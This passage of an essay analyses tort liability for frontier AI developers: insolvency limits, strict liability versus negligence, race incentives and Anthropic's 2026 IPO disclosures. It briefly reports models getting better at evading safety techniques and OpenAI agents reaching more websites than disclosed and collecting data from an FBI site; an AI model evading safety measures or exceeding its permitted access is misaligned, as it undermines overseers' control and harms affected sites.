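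Companies also take on too many dangerous projects. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with 100 million dollars in assets may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can lose only the 100 million. Insurance premiums would make the utility pay for the rest of the risk, but an injurer who couldn't pay for all the harm has little reason to buy insurance. Someone with 30,000 dollars who buys 100,000 dollars of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) therefore considers requiring insurance for anyone who engages in the activity.

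### Three safety regimes

Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI developer with 5 billion dollars in assets that runs a 2 percent risk of causing a 200-billion-dollar catastrophe. The developer can choose a basic, an advanced or a comprehensive safety regime, each safer and more expensive than the one before. The table shows the cost of each regime plus the remaining expected loss, first for society and then for a strictly liable developer that can lose at most 5 billion dollars.

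| Safety regime | Cost (millions of dollars) | Remaining risk | Total for society (millions) | Total for the developer (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Society does best with the comprehensive regime, but the developer buys the basic one. The advanced regime would cost another 40 million dollars and prevent a billion dollars of expected harm. But it would save the developer only 25 million, because it lowers the chance of losing 5 billion by half a percentage point. The comprehensive regime is an even worse bargain for the developer, because it would cost a further 150 million dollars and save another 20 million.

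The advanced regime would pay for itself if the developer had at least 8 billion dollars to lose, and the comprehensive regime would if it had at least 37.5 billion (150 million divided by 0.4 percent). Both figures are far below the 200 billion dollars of harm, which suggests that a developer with only a few regimes to choose from might take proper care even if it could pay for only a fifth of the damage. In Shavell's model, however, the injurer can adjust its care by any small amount, so any shortfall in assets reduces care at least slightly.

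The developer also has too little reason to abandon the project. Even with the comprehensive regime, the project costs society 400 million dollars in safety spending and expected harm, so it should go ahead only if it is worth more than that. But the developer will go ahead if the project is worth more than 60 million. It would carry out a project worth 100 million dollars and use the basic regime, at an expected cost to society of about 2 billion.

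### When safety spending uses up the same money

Shavell assumed that care costs the injurer effort and leaves its assets intact, as when a driver pays attention. An AI developer pays for safety in salaries and computing time, and each dollar it spends is a dollar that victims cannot collect later. The developer then minimizes

x + p(x)(y − x)

If a ruinous accident happens, a dollar spent on care would have gone to the victims anyway, so spending it costs the owners only 1 − p(x) dollars on average. Beard's *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) showed that this hidden subsidy can lead an injurer facing bankruptcy to take too much care. Miceli and Segerson's *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (2002) finds that, under strict liability, the poorest injurers take too little care. As assets rise, care rises past the efficient level, then drops back to it once the injurer can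 pay in full. Friehe and Tabbach's *Judgment Proofness and the Choice between Monetary and Nonmonetary Care* (2014) finds that injurers can also overspend on care under negligence.

For rare catastrophes the subsidy is tiny. If the chance of an accident were one in two, a dollar of care would cost the owners 50 cents, but at a risk of 2 percent or less it costs them at least 98 cents. In Ramakrishnan's example, correcting for the subsidy lowers the developer's total for each regime by less than a million dollars, and the basic regime remains the cheapest. Shavell mentioned the complication in a note and judged that "the effect is not important", which is right for rare catastrophes.

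*The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) makes a further objection to Beard: the subsidy exists only if shareholders leave spare cash in the company, where victims could reach it. Sensible shareholders would pay that cash out to themselves as dividends, and every dollar of care would again cost them a full dollar. Very poor companies also can't spend money they don't have, so a start-up with 100 million dollars could not buy the comprehensive regime under any liability rule.

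### Whether negligence does better

Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue for negligence. Under strict liability, a safer developer is less likely to be ruined, but a catastrophe still ruins it. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. If courts decide that the advanced regime is reasonable care, complying costs $50 million. The cheapest way of falling short, the basic regime, costs an expected $60 million, so the developer complies. Shavell reached the same conclusion in general terms in 1986, finding that some injurers who would take too little care under strict liability will take the efficient level under negligence.

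But this developer will not buy the comprehensive regime under negligence either. If courts demanded it, complying would cost 200 million dollars, so the developer would choose the basic regime instead, at an expected cost of 60 million, and risk bankruptcy. The courts would end up with a worse regime than if they had demanded the advanced one. Ganuza and Gómez (2008), in *Realistic Standards*, prove that, in general, courts get the most care out of an injurer with limited assets by demanding no more than it is willing to provide. For this developer, that means precautions costing at most 60 million dollars.

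This would be hard to build into the law because courts would have to let a poor company take less care than a rich one running the same risk, which would reward companies for keeping their assets low. Negligence law ordinarily does not adjust the required level of care to the defendant's wealth.

Stremitzer and Tabbach (2009), in *Insolvency and Biased Standards*, give a way to calculate how much a developer must have at stake before it will meet a given standard under negligence. For each regime that falls short of the standard, their method divides the money saved by the probability of an accident under that regime. The largest result is the amount the developer needs. If the standard is the comprehensive regime, a developer that stops at the advanced one saves 150 million dollars and runs a 0.5 percent risk, which gives 30 billion dollars. The other two options give smaller figures, so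 the requirement is 30 billion under negligence, compared with 37.5 billion under strict liability. If the standard is the advanced regime, the requirement is 4 billion under negligence and 8 billion under strict liability. Negligence therefore helps most with the advanced regime, where it halves the assets needed, and reduces them by only a fifth for the comprehensive regime.

Even this advantage depends on how courts handle causation. The calculations so far assume that a negligent developer must pay for the entire catastrophe, but in principle it owes only for harm that its carelessness caused. The advanced regime would still leave a 0.5 percent risk, so half of all catastrophes under the basic regime would have happened anyway. If courts could identify those cases and excuse the developer, the basic regime would cost it 10 million dollars plus 0.5 percent of 5 billion, or 35 million.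 Complying would cost 50 million, so the developer would go back to the basic regime. Stremitzer and Tabbach prove that when courts set the standard at the socially best level but hold injurers liable only for harm their carelessness caused, a negligence rule produces the same care as strict liability.

Courts can seldom tell whether an accident would have happened without the defendant's carelessness, and some don't require claimants to prove that it wouldn't have. In *Evers v. Dollinger* (1984), a medical malpractice case, New Jersey's Supreme Court let the jury decide causation once there was evidence that the defendant's carelessness had increased the risk. If courts then award full damages, the advantage of negligence remains. It also remains under proportional liability, which makes the defendant pay a share of the harm equal to the probability that its carelessness was the cause. Here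 the share would be half of 200 billion dollars, which is still twenty times what the developer owns, so the developer would lose everything in every catastrophe. But a court that required causation to be more likely than not would dismiss the claim, because the probability is exactly 50 percent. The basic regime would then cost the developer only 10 million dollars.

For the incentive to work, the developer must also expect a jury to recognize reasonable care after a disaster. Hindsight bias tends to make people who know the outcome think the defendant should have seen it coming. Suppose the developer buys the advanced regime but expects a probability q that a jury would still find it negligent after a catastrophe. Its expected cost is then 50 million dollars plus q times 25 million, which exceeds the 60 million for the basic regime once q passes 40 percent. A developer could easily be that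 pessimistic about the verdict after a 200-billion-dollar disaster. Ramakrishnan accepts that the incentive depends on how well courts' judgments track the reduction in risk.

Ramakrishnan also makes an argument that relies less on exact numbers. Under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its executives that following best practices in testing and safeguards offers some protection against ruin. The lawyer can't say this under strict liability, so Ramakrishnan expects lawyers and compliance staff to lose influence to businesspeople and programmers who may be less sensitive to the risks.

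### Precautions that make a disaster smaller

Some precautions limit the damage an accident does without making it less likely. For example, a developer might release a model to a few customers first or restrict the computer systems it can reach. In *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004) find that under strict liability, an injurer who expects to be insolvent after an accident spends nothing on precautions of this kind. Such precautions would reduce the harm to victims, but the injurer would still lose everything.

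Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1 percent chance of disaster. A disaster could cause a trillion dollars of damage under the cautious release and 5 trillion under a bolder, more profitable one. Under strict liability, the developer would lose all its assets in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release.

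Negligence liability gives the developer some reason for caution, because a jury may excuse a developer that chose the safer option. If the developer has 900 billion dollars, a 1 percent chance of losing it all is an expected loss of 9 billion. If a cautious release made a jury ten percentage points more likely to clear the developer, it would cut that expected loss by 900 million dollars, and the developer would give up as much as that in profit to release the model cautiously. But the cautious release prevents 40 billion dollars of expected harm, so the incentive is still far too weak.

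### Limited liability, bankruptcy and asset shielding

The assets that count in these models are the company's, not its owners'. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested, but the company's creditors cannot claim the shareholders' homes or other savings. This lets many strangers finance a risky business, but it also leaves part of the risk with anyone the business injures.

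A company that cannot pay may file for bankruptcy, which in the United States automatically pauses most lawsuits against it. Lenders have first claim on any property pledged to them as collateral. Victims usually share what remains with the company's other unsecured creditors, and shareholders are paid last. Victims may therefore collect much less than the company's total assets. AI developers have made unusually large commitments to their suppliers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly 800 billion dollars. If Anthropic went bankrupt, it could abandon those contracts, but the suppliers could then claim damages from the same pool of money as the victims. A company close to bankruptcy may also seek out risk, which economists call gambling for resurrection.

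Companies can also act in advance to reduce how much they could lose in a lawsuit. In 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills. Van 't Veld and colleagues describe how the industry responded. Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced they would carry less oil to the United States in their own ships. Refiners that used to take ownership of oil at the seller's port began waiting until it reached their plants. A Texas trader offered to own the oil during the voyage, and bear the risk of a spill, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Some shipowners divided their fleets into companies with one ship each, so that a claim over one tanker could not reach the others. Single-ship companies owned 29.6 percent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 percent in 1991. The Act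 came near the end of that period, so it cannot explain the whole increase.

Courts sometimes stop companies from shielding their assets. In October 2021 Johnson & Johnson, which faced tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder caused cancer, moved those liabilities into a new subsidiary that filed for bankruptcy two days later. A federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in January 2023 because Johnson & Johnson had promised the subsidiary so much money that it was not in financial distress. Two later attempts to resolve the claims through bankruptcy also failed. A company that left its subsidiary with less money might have found it easier to show distress.

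Parent companies have strong protection from liability if they stay out of their subsidiaries' operations. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable for a subsidiary's conduct merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary, but is liable for its own part in running the polluting plant. By analogy, a technology company that helped decide how its AI subsidiary tested a model would face a greater risk of liability than one that only supplied money, so the rule could discourage a parent from supervising safety.

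A frontier developer would find it harder than a shipowner to split itself up, because its researchers, models and computers work together. But it could lease the computers instead of owning them. In a reported deal worth about 36 billion dollars, a separate company would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The purpose is to raise money, not to avoid lawsuits, but anyone harmed by Anthropic could not seize chips that belong to another company. A developer might also leave the riskiest uses to small companies that license its models. It would still be liable for its own negligence, but the small companies would have few assets to lose. Miceli and Segerson point out that victims will not sue if the legal costs would use up whatever the defendant has left, so some of these companies would not be worth suing.

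### Developers worth a trillion dollars

The 5-billion-dollar developer in Ramakrishnan's example is much poorer than today's largest ones. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had 131 billion dollars on hand when it filed to go public in October 2026. It then sold about 81 billion dollars of shares, and investors valued it at roughly 1.75 trillion dollars at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The 131 billion alone is more than three times the 37.5 billion dollars at which a strictly liable developer would buy the comprehensive regime. Anthropic could therefore pay for many serious accidents, and for those the judgment-proof problem has largely disappeared.

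A company can also pay more than its cash by selling new shares. Investors will buy them as long as they expect the company's profits to be worth more than its debts. In the model of van ’t Veld and colleagues, shareholders therefore pay damages up to the company's market value and abandon it if the damages are higher. By that reasoning, Anthropic's owners might pay claims of up to $1.75 trillion.

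The model assumes, however, that an accident leaves the business intact, as a chemical spill may leave the factory undamaged. Share prices depend on what investors expect a company to earn in the future, and these expectations make up most of Anthropic's 1.75 trillion dollar value. If its AI caused a catastrophe, customers might leave and governments might ban the AI or take control of the company. Selling the business to a competitor might not raise much either, because competitors would probably be in trouble too. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning about "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI", which could hurt the company even if its own models were not to blame.

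If a catastrophe destroyed 80 percent of the 1.75 trillion dollars, victims could collect at most 350 billion, a fifth of what the company had seemed able to pay the day before. A diversified company would lose less of its value. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, earns most of its revenue from advertising, and people would probably keep using its search engine after an AI disaster.

The fall in value would also cost the owners 1.4 trillion dollars before anyone sued, so a rich developer has a strong reason to avoid catastrophe even without tort law. But most of that deterrence comes from customers and governments, and lawsuits could add at most the remaining 350 billion. The owners' total loss also cannot exceed 1.75 trillion dollars, whether the harm is 2 trillion or 20 trillion.

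Smaller companies remain in the position Shavell described. Many can now adapt powerful models whose weights are public, and they may have only a few million dollars. In Ramakrishnan's example, a strictly liable developer with less than a billion dollars would not buy even the basic regime.

### Harms that no assets could cover

For the largest harms, every company is judgment-proof. When US agencies write safety rules, they value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, a pandemic that killed a million people would cause more than $10 trillion of harm, over five times Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. Even if victims could collect the company's entire value, it would take into account less than 18 cents of each dollar of expected harm.

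Weil calls such risks uninsurable, meaning that nobody could collect the full award from the developer or its insurers. Anthropic similarly warned investors that a catastrophic incident could create losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Anthropic also told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If everyone died, there would be no claimants and no courts, so a developer would pay nothing for causing human extinction, however rich it was. Its owners and staff have a powerful reason to prevent extinction because they value their own lives and other people's, but the prospect of a lawsuit does not strengthen that reason.

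## Developers who expect transformative gains

Caution takes money, as with the 50-million-dollar safety regime discussed earlier, but a frontier developer often loses more from the delay. If it spends three more months testing a model, a competitor may release its own first and take some of the developer's customers and investors. Some people in the industry expect the eventual winner to earn trillions of dollars from AI that can do most human work. A developer can't lose more in court than it owns, so liability deters it least when the possible gain is largest.

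### When moving fast pays

Suppose that moving fast raises a developer's chance of winning by Δw and the chance of a catastrophe by Δp. The prize is worth V to the developer, and a catastrophe would cost it L. It does better by moving fast when

Δw × V > Δp × L

Liability can affect this decision only by raising L, and insolvency caps L however much harm the catastrophe does.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. A developer is competing for a prize of 5 trillion dollars. Caution would lower its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, an expected loss of 250 billion dollars. Caution would also lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, which saves the developer an expected 10 billion dollars if it has 1 trillion to lose. The developer therefore moves fast and expects to be 240 billion dollars better off. Caution would break even only if the developer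 had 25 trillion dollars to lose, about fourteen times Anthropic's value after its first day of trading.

These numbers could be badly wrong without changing the result. With 1 trillion dollars at stake, the developer would choose caution only if it reduced its chance of winning by less than 0.2 points, or if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 25 points. If the prize were 200 billion dollars, as it might be for a very successful ordinary product, 5 points would be worth 10 billion and the two sides would already balance. A threat of damages that restrains a company in an ordinary market can therefore have almost no effect on one that expects to transform the economy.

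A catastrophe might also destroy the prize. Suppose a careful developer has a 30 percent chance of winning and runs a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, while a fast one has a 35 percent chance and runs a 2 percent risk. The chance of winning the prize and then losing it to a catastrophe is 0.3 percent for the careful developer and 0.7 percent for the fast one. That difference costs the fast developer another 20 billion dollars in expectation, but still leaves it 220 billion ahead.

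### Gains taken from rivals

Two separate problems push the developer toward speed, and people often confuse them. Its losses are capped, and part of its gain comes at the expense of its rivals. If this developer doesn't win, another probably will, and the public will get similar technology, perhaps a little later. Economists found the same pattern in patent races, where each company counts the whole patent as a gain even though a competitor might have made the invention a month later.

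Making the developer pay in full would solve only the first problem. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10 trillion dollars of harm and the developer could pay all of it. Each extra percentage point of risk would then cost the developer 100 billion dollars in expectation, still less than the 250 billion it gains by moving fast. Now suppose society gains only 500 billion dollars when this developer wins instead of a rival, because its technology arrives sooner or works better. Raising the developer's chance of winning by five percentage points is then worth 25 billion dollars to society, against 100 billion of expected harm. Moving fast would therefore leave society 75 billion dollars worse off, even though the developer would still gain 150 billion after paying for the harm.

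In this example, society would want the developer to slow down if a catastrophe would cause more than $2.5 trillion in harm, but a developer facing full liability would slow down only if the harm would exceed $25 trillion. No company could pay damages that large.

Much depends on the assumed 500 billion dollars. If faster development brought medical cures forward by a year, society could gain far more, and the developer would receive only part of that gain. Speed might then be worth the risk. People who disagree about whether developers move too fast often disagree about how much faster development is worth, and tort law has no good way to settle that.

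Weil (2024) acknowledges in *The limits of liability* that a winner-take-all race may distort developers' decisions in ways that liability would not correct. In Weil's example, a leading developer publishes details of its model and training, competitors use them to catch up, and the leaders respond by hurrying and taking less care. The publication may have contributed to a later accident, but the connection is too remote for a lawsuit. Weil also thinks markets will produce too little safety research, because competitors can copy a good idea without paying for it, and suggests prizes and public subsidies.

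### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) describes competition between developers as a prisoner's dilemma. They might all prefer to slow down together, but each fears that the others would take advantage if it slowed down alone. Friedman expects the first company with a highly capable general-purpose model to gain market share, easier access to capital and possibly geopolitical influence.

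The earlier figures illustrate this with two equally matched developers. If one moves fast while the other is careful, it takes 5 percentage points of the other's chance of winning. Each developer that moves fast also adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that would cost both companies 1 trillion dollars. The table shows one developer's expected gain or loss, in billions of dollars, compared with both being careful.

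| | Rival is careful | Rival moves fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 0 | −260 |
| Developer moves fast | +240 | −20 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer is 240 billion dollars better off moving fast. The rival faces the same choice, so both move fast. Neither improves its chance of winning, and each ends up 20 billion dollars worse off than if both had been careful. The public bears the rest of the added risk.

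Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has described a similar choice. In remarks that Friedman quotes, Musk recalls "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots because he feared their dangers, then concluding that other people would build them anyway. This reasoning further weakens liability as a deterrent. A developer that believes the catastrophe is equally likely whether or not it takes part will estimate its own contribution, Δp, as near zero, and no amount of damages will change its decision.

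The model leaves out ways that companies might cooperate. They compete year after year and can see one another's releases, so each could stay careful as long as the others did. They could also sign safety agreements, which Friedman thinks antitrust law would probably allow. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building highly capable AI first, and to help it instead. But such promises are hard to verify. Using a formal model of an AI race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found in 2013 that more competitors can increase the danger, and that the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

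It is also unclear whether the winner would take nearly everything. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that other companies would soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model and that open Chinese models would do so within a year and a half. If leads are that short, a developer would lose little by spending a few months on testing. But a small lead could become a large one if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to potential shareholders, to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates that work.

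Weil warns that if one country imposes strict liability rules, AI development may move to places without them. Courts could still hold a foreign developer liable for injuries in their country, but they would struggle to collect from a company with few assets there. In testimony to the Canadian Parliament published on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, said that liability could be useful but would not remove the incentive to race for superintelligence.

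### Why a developer may expect to lose less

A developer acts on its own estimate of the risk. If it believes that haste adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe when it actually adds a full point, it will count only 1 billion of the 10 billion dollars it should expect to lose. Raising the damages would not correct this mistake. Whoever leads the race is also likely to have underestimated the danger, because of the winner's curse. Better measurement would help, but according to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result".

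A developer may even believe that it makes the world safer by winning. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's founders told investors they started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. If a more careless developer would probably win otherwise, moving fast could lower the total risk, making Δp negative. This could be true of one company, but competing companies cannot all be the safest.

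Some developers might expect a government rescue. How much this weakens deterrence depends on whom the rescue protects. In 2008 the US government kept the insurer AIG in business but took almost 80 percent of its shares. In 2009 it saved General Motors, but the carmaker's shareholders lost nearly everything. Owners who expect similar treatment still have a lot to lose. Lenders often do better in a rescue, so they have less reason to insist on caution.

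Finally, a developer might doubt that money or courts will matter much after AI transforms society. OpenAI has warned investors in its for-profit business that it may be "difficult to know what role money will play" once AI surpasses people at most work. A developer that sees a 50% chance that courts and money will keep working as they do now would halve the damages it expects to pay. Its expected gains may not shrink as much, because some founders want influence as well as profit. This argument is speculative, since there is little evidence that developers discount lawsuits this way. Weil raises the more concrete possibility that governments might nationalize the leading developers. Many governments are immune from lawsuits by default, and officials usually care more about politics than about damages.

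### Gambling for resurrection

The prospect of a very large judgment could also make a developer more reckless. Companies near insolvency sometimes "gamble for resurrection", taking risky bets because their owners keep the gains and creditors bear the losses. Ramakrishnan considers a developer that learns it has caused more harm than it can pay for. The lawsuit may take years, and in the meantime the developer has reason to take further risks that might earn enough to pay the judgment and survive.

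Suppose the judgment will be 300 billion dollars. If the developer continues as before, it will have 150 billion when the judgment arrives, all of which will go to the victims, and the owners will get nothing. It could instead rush out a more powerful AI system, with a 10 percent chance of making the company worth 1 trillion dollars and a 90 percent chance of leaving it worthless. This lowers the company's expected value to 100 billion. But the owners would keep 700 billion if it worked, so they expect 70 billion instead of nothing. The victims' expected compensation falls from 150 billion to 30 billion. If the rushed system might also cause a second catastrophe, that would not deter the owners, because they would have nothing left to lose.

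With these figures, the gamble is worthwhile for the owners if they think the chance of losing the case is above about 42 percent. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule may reduce the temptation to gamble, because a developer that took care is less likely to owe anything, and a jury might hold later recklessness against it. An expected government bailout does not remove the problem either. The executives who make the decision usually lose far more money, status and power if the company fails.

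The best-known examples are the American savings and loan associations of the 1980s, many of which were already insolvent when they put federally insured deposits into speculative property. Evidence from other companies is mixed. Eisdorfer found in 2008 that financially distressed firms took investment risks at their creditors' expense, but Andrade and Kaplan found no sign of this in their 1998 study of 31 heavily indebted companies in distress. One reason may be that lenders limit risky behavior in their contracts. People whom an AI system might later injure have no such contract with its developer.

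A developer could also get into financial trouble without a lawsuit. Anthropic, for example, would struggle to pay its commitments for computing power if its revenue stopped growing. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer in financial trouble might decide its best chance of survival is to race even faster toward superhuman AI, with catastrophic results for everyone else.

### Who might hold a developer back

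Defenders of liability can rightly reply that valuable companies have the most to lose, but those losses are small beside the gains developers imagine. If Anthropic's owners have 1.75 trillion dollars at stake, one percentage point of catastrophe risk costs them 17.5 billion in expectation, far less than the 250 billion they would give up by being careful. Slowing down would also put their 1.75 trillion at risk, because much of that market value reflects investors' hopes that Anthropic will do well in the AI race. The reply is stronger for Alphabet, whose advertising business would probably survive if the company came second in AI.

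A developer's lenders and outside investors may be more cautious than its founders. Lenders get no share of the profits, so they have little to gain from speed. Investors who own shares in several developers gain nothing when one takes business from another, and a catastrophe would damage most of their other investments. An investor who owned a small piece of every large company would therefore want developers to be careful even if developers could not be sued.

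But such investors have little control over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of its directors, and the law requires Anthropic to balance shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and its mission of developing AI responsibly. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust will do much for AI safety and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the people who can pause a release would keep that power after a missed revenue target.

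Mark Levine, who represents a large investor as New York City's comptroller, urged Anthropic to delay selling shares until it had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to Insurance Journal's *NYC Comptroller Levine Urges Anthropic to Pause US IPO* (2026). Anthropic went ahead about five weeks later, and investors as a group were evidently willing to accept the risk.

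Insurers can demand precautions too, but only for risks they agree to cover. Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that Anthropic's current policies may not give "sufficient coverage" for a serious AI incident. Directors may have more personal reasons for caution, since shareholders can sue them. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic disclosed that insurance against such suits is becoming more expensive.

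A lawsuit can also damage a company's reputation, which may cost the company more than the award. Ramakrishnan cites a review by the legal scholar Brian Fitzpatrick, who concludes from several empirical studies that reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose in court. One of those studies, by Karpoff and Lott (1993), found that legal penalties accounted for little of the value companies lost after news of fraud. The result may not apply to harm done to strangers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies that committed environmental violations lost roughly as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which left little room for a reputational loss. Customers who would leave a company that cheats them may keep buying from one that pollutes someone else's river. Similarly, an AI developer's customers might react more strongly to a chatbot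 that deceives them than to a small chance of a pandemic.

### What developers disclose and do

Anthropic's prospectus is the most detailed public statement by a frontier developer about its liability risks. It includes 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay. The length shows little about what executives worry about, because shareholders can sue a company that failed to warn them, which gives its lawyers a strong reason to list whatever might go wrong. The law also requires companies to disclose only risks to the investment, which explains why Chakravorti (2026) complains, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, that the filing has little about risks to everyone else.

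Still, Anthropic acknowledges both sides of the decision rule. According to EconoTimes, it warned that a severe incident could expose it to liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust, but also that delaying or withholding a model for safety reasons could hurt its competitive position. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who considers misbehaving AI agents an investment risk, partly because of legal liability. Neither Anthropic nor the analyst gives figures showing which risk is greater.

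Anthropic's legal losses so far have been small relative to its wealth. It paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, about 1 percent of the cash it had when it filed the prospectus, and Sellers notes that its insurance did not cover the whole amount. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit, so future disputes could cost much more.

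The lawsuits against OpenAI contain the most direct allegation that a developer put competition ahead of safety. The parents of Adam Raine allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by one day. They say that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Ramakrishnan notes similar claims in several other complaints. In one, the plaintiffs allege that Microsoft approved the launch through a joint safety board despite knowing that testing had been shortened. No court has yet decided whether any of this is true. If it is, the prospect of being sued did not stop OpenAI from rushing safety testing to launch before a competitor.

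Developers have made safety changes after lawsuits, including OpenAI's parental controls and Character.AI's restrictions on users under 18. These changes probably lost the companies some young users, but they did not slow the development of more capable models. This is consistent with the decision rule, under which liability can lead developers to take precautions that barely set them back in the race, even when it cannot make them delay.

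Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that in November Anthropic nonetheless put off training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no incident had prompted it. A company that cared only about winning would not do this unless it thought the delay would barely set it back. That may well have been true, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. But according to Nolan, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, so the company may also have delayed out of concern about that risk.

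Anthropic is less willing to make larger sacrifices alone. In June 2026 it suggested that a slowdown might benefit the world if its competitors agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will slow down substantially only if the whole industry does. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would ask for shared limits, because it would gain from caution only if its rivals had to be careful too. Other motives are possible, since some critics dismiss such warnings as marketing, and a rich company may welcome rules that its smaller competitors would struggle to follow. In October, Anthropic told Governor Newsom of California that officials should be able to ask courts to block the release of dangerous models, according to Rozen's *Anthropic Tells California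 Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI* (2026).

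## Harms that never reach a judgment: proof, causation and hidden evidence

Even a developer that could pay for the harm it causes pays nothing unless somebody brings a successful claim. Some injured people never find out that an AI model was involved, and others know but cannot prove their case. Developers can expect this, so every obstacle to a valid claim also weakens their incentive to be careful.

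### One claim in four

If only one valid claim in four succeeds, a developer's expected payment is a quarter of the harm. The developer in the earlier example, which faces a 1 percent chance of a 500,000-dollar injury, would then expect to pay 1,250 dollars instead of 5,000. It would still buy a 1,000-dollar fix but not a 2,000-dollar one, even though the 2,000-dollar fix would prevent more than twice as much harm as it costs.

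Success rates can be this low even if no single obstacle is large. Suppose a victim must discover that AI was involved, identify the company responsible, find a court that can hear the case, prove carelessness and prove causation. If three-quarters of the victims who reach each stage get past it, only about 24 percent get past all five.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* distinguishes the chance of escaping suit, which reduces expected damages by a fixed proportion, from insolvency, which caps them. The distinction matters for precautions that make a disaster smaller. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer can release a model cautiously or boldly. Either way the chance of disaster is 1 percent, but the disaster would cost 1 trillion dollars after a cautious release and 5 trillion after a bold one. A developer that could pay any sum but had a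 75 percent chance of escaping suit would expect to pay 2.5 billion dollars if cautious and 12.5 billion if bold. It would therefore give up as much as 10 billion dollars of profit to be cautious, while under strict liability the insolvent developer discussed earlier would give up nothing.

Escaped suits and insolvency are worse together. Shavell's correction for escaped suits would multiply damages by four when one claim in four succeeds. If a developer with 5 billion dollars does 3 billion dollars of harm, the corrected award is 12 billion, but the developer can pay only 5 billion. Its expected payment is therefore 1.25 billion dollars, less than half the harm. So the correction works for ordinary accidents but not for very large ones. A negligence rule sometimes helps with insolvency, but it does not help with escaped suits. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that once claimants must prove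 that carelessness caused the harm, injurers who may escape suit take the same care under negligence as under strict liability.

### Unknown, distant and small defendants and losses

A person who loses money to a persuasive fraudulent email cannot tell whether a model wrote it, let alone whose model. Organizations with security staff can also miss an AI intruder. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had reached twelve more websites than the company had first disclosed, and that an outside researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, had found the agents collecting data from an FBI crime-statistics site. In California, the time limit for suing generally starts only when victims have reason to suspect wrongdoing, which protects people who find out late but not those who never do.

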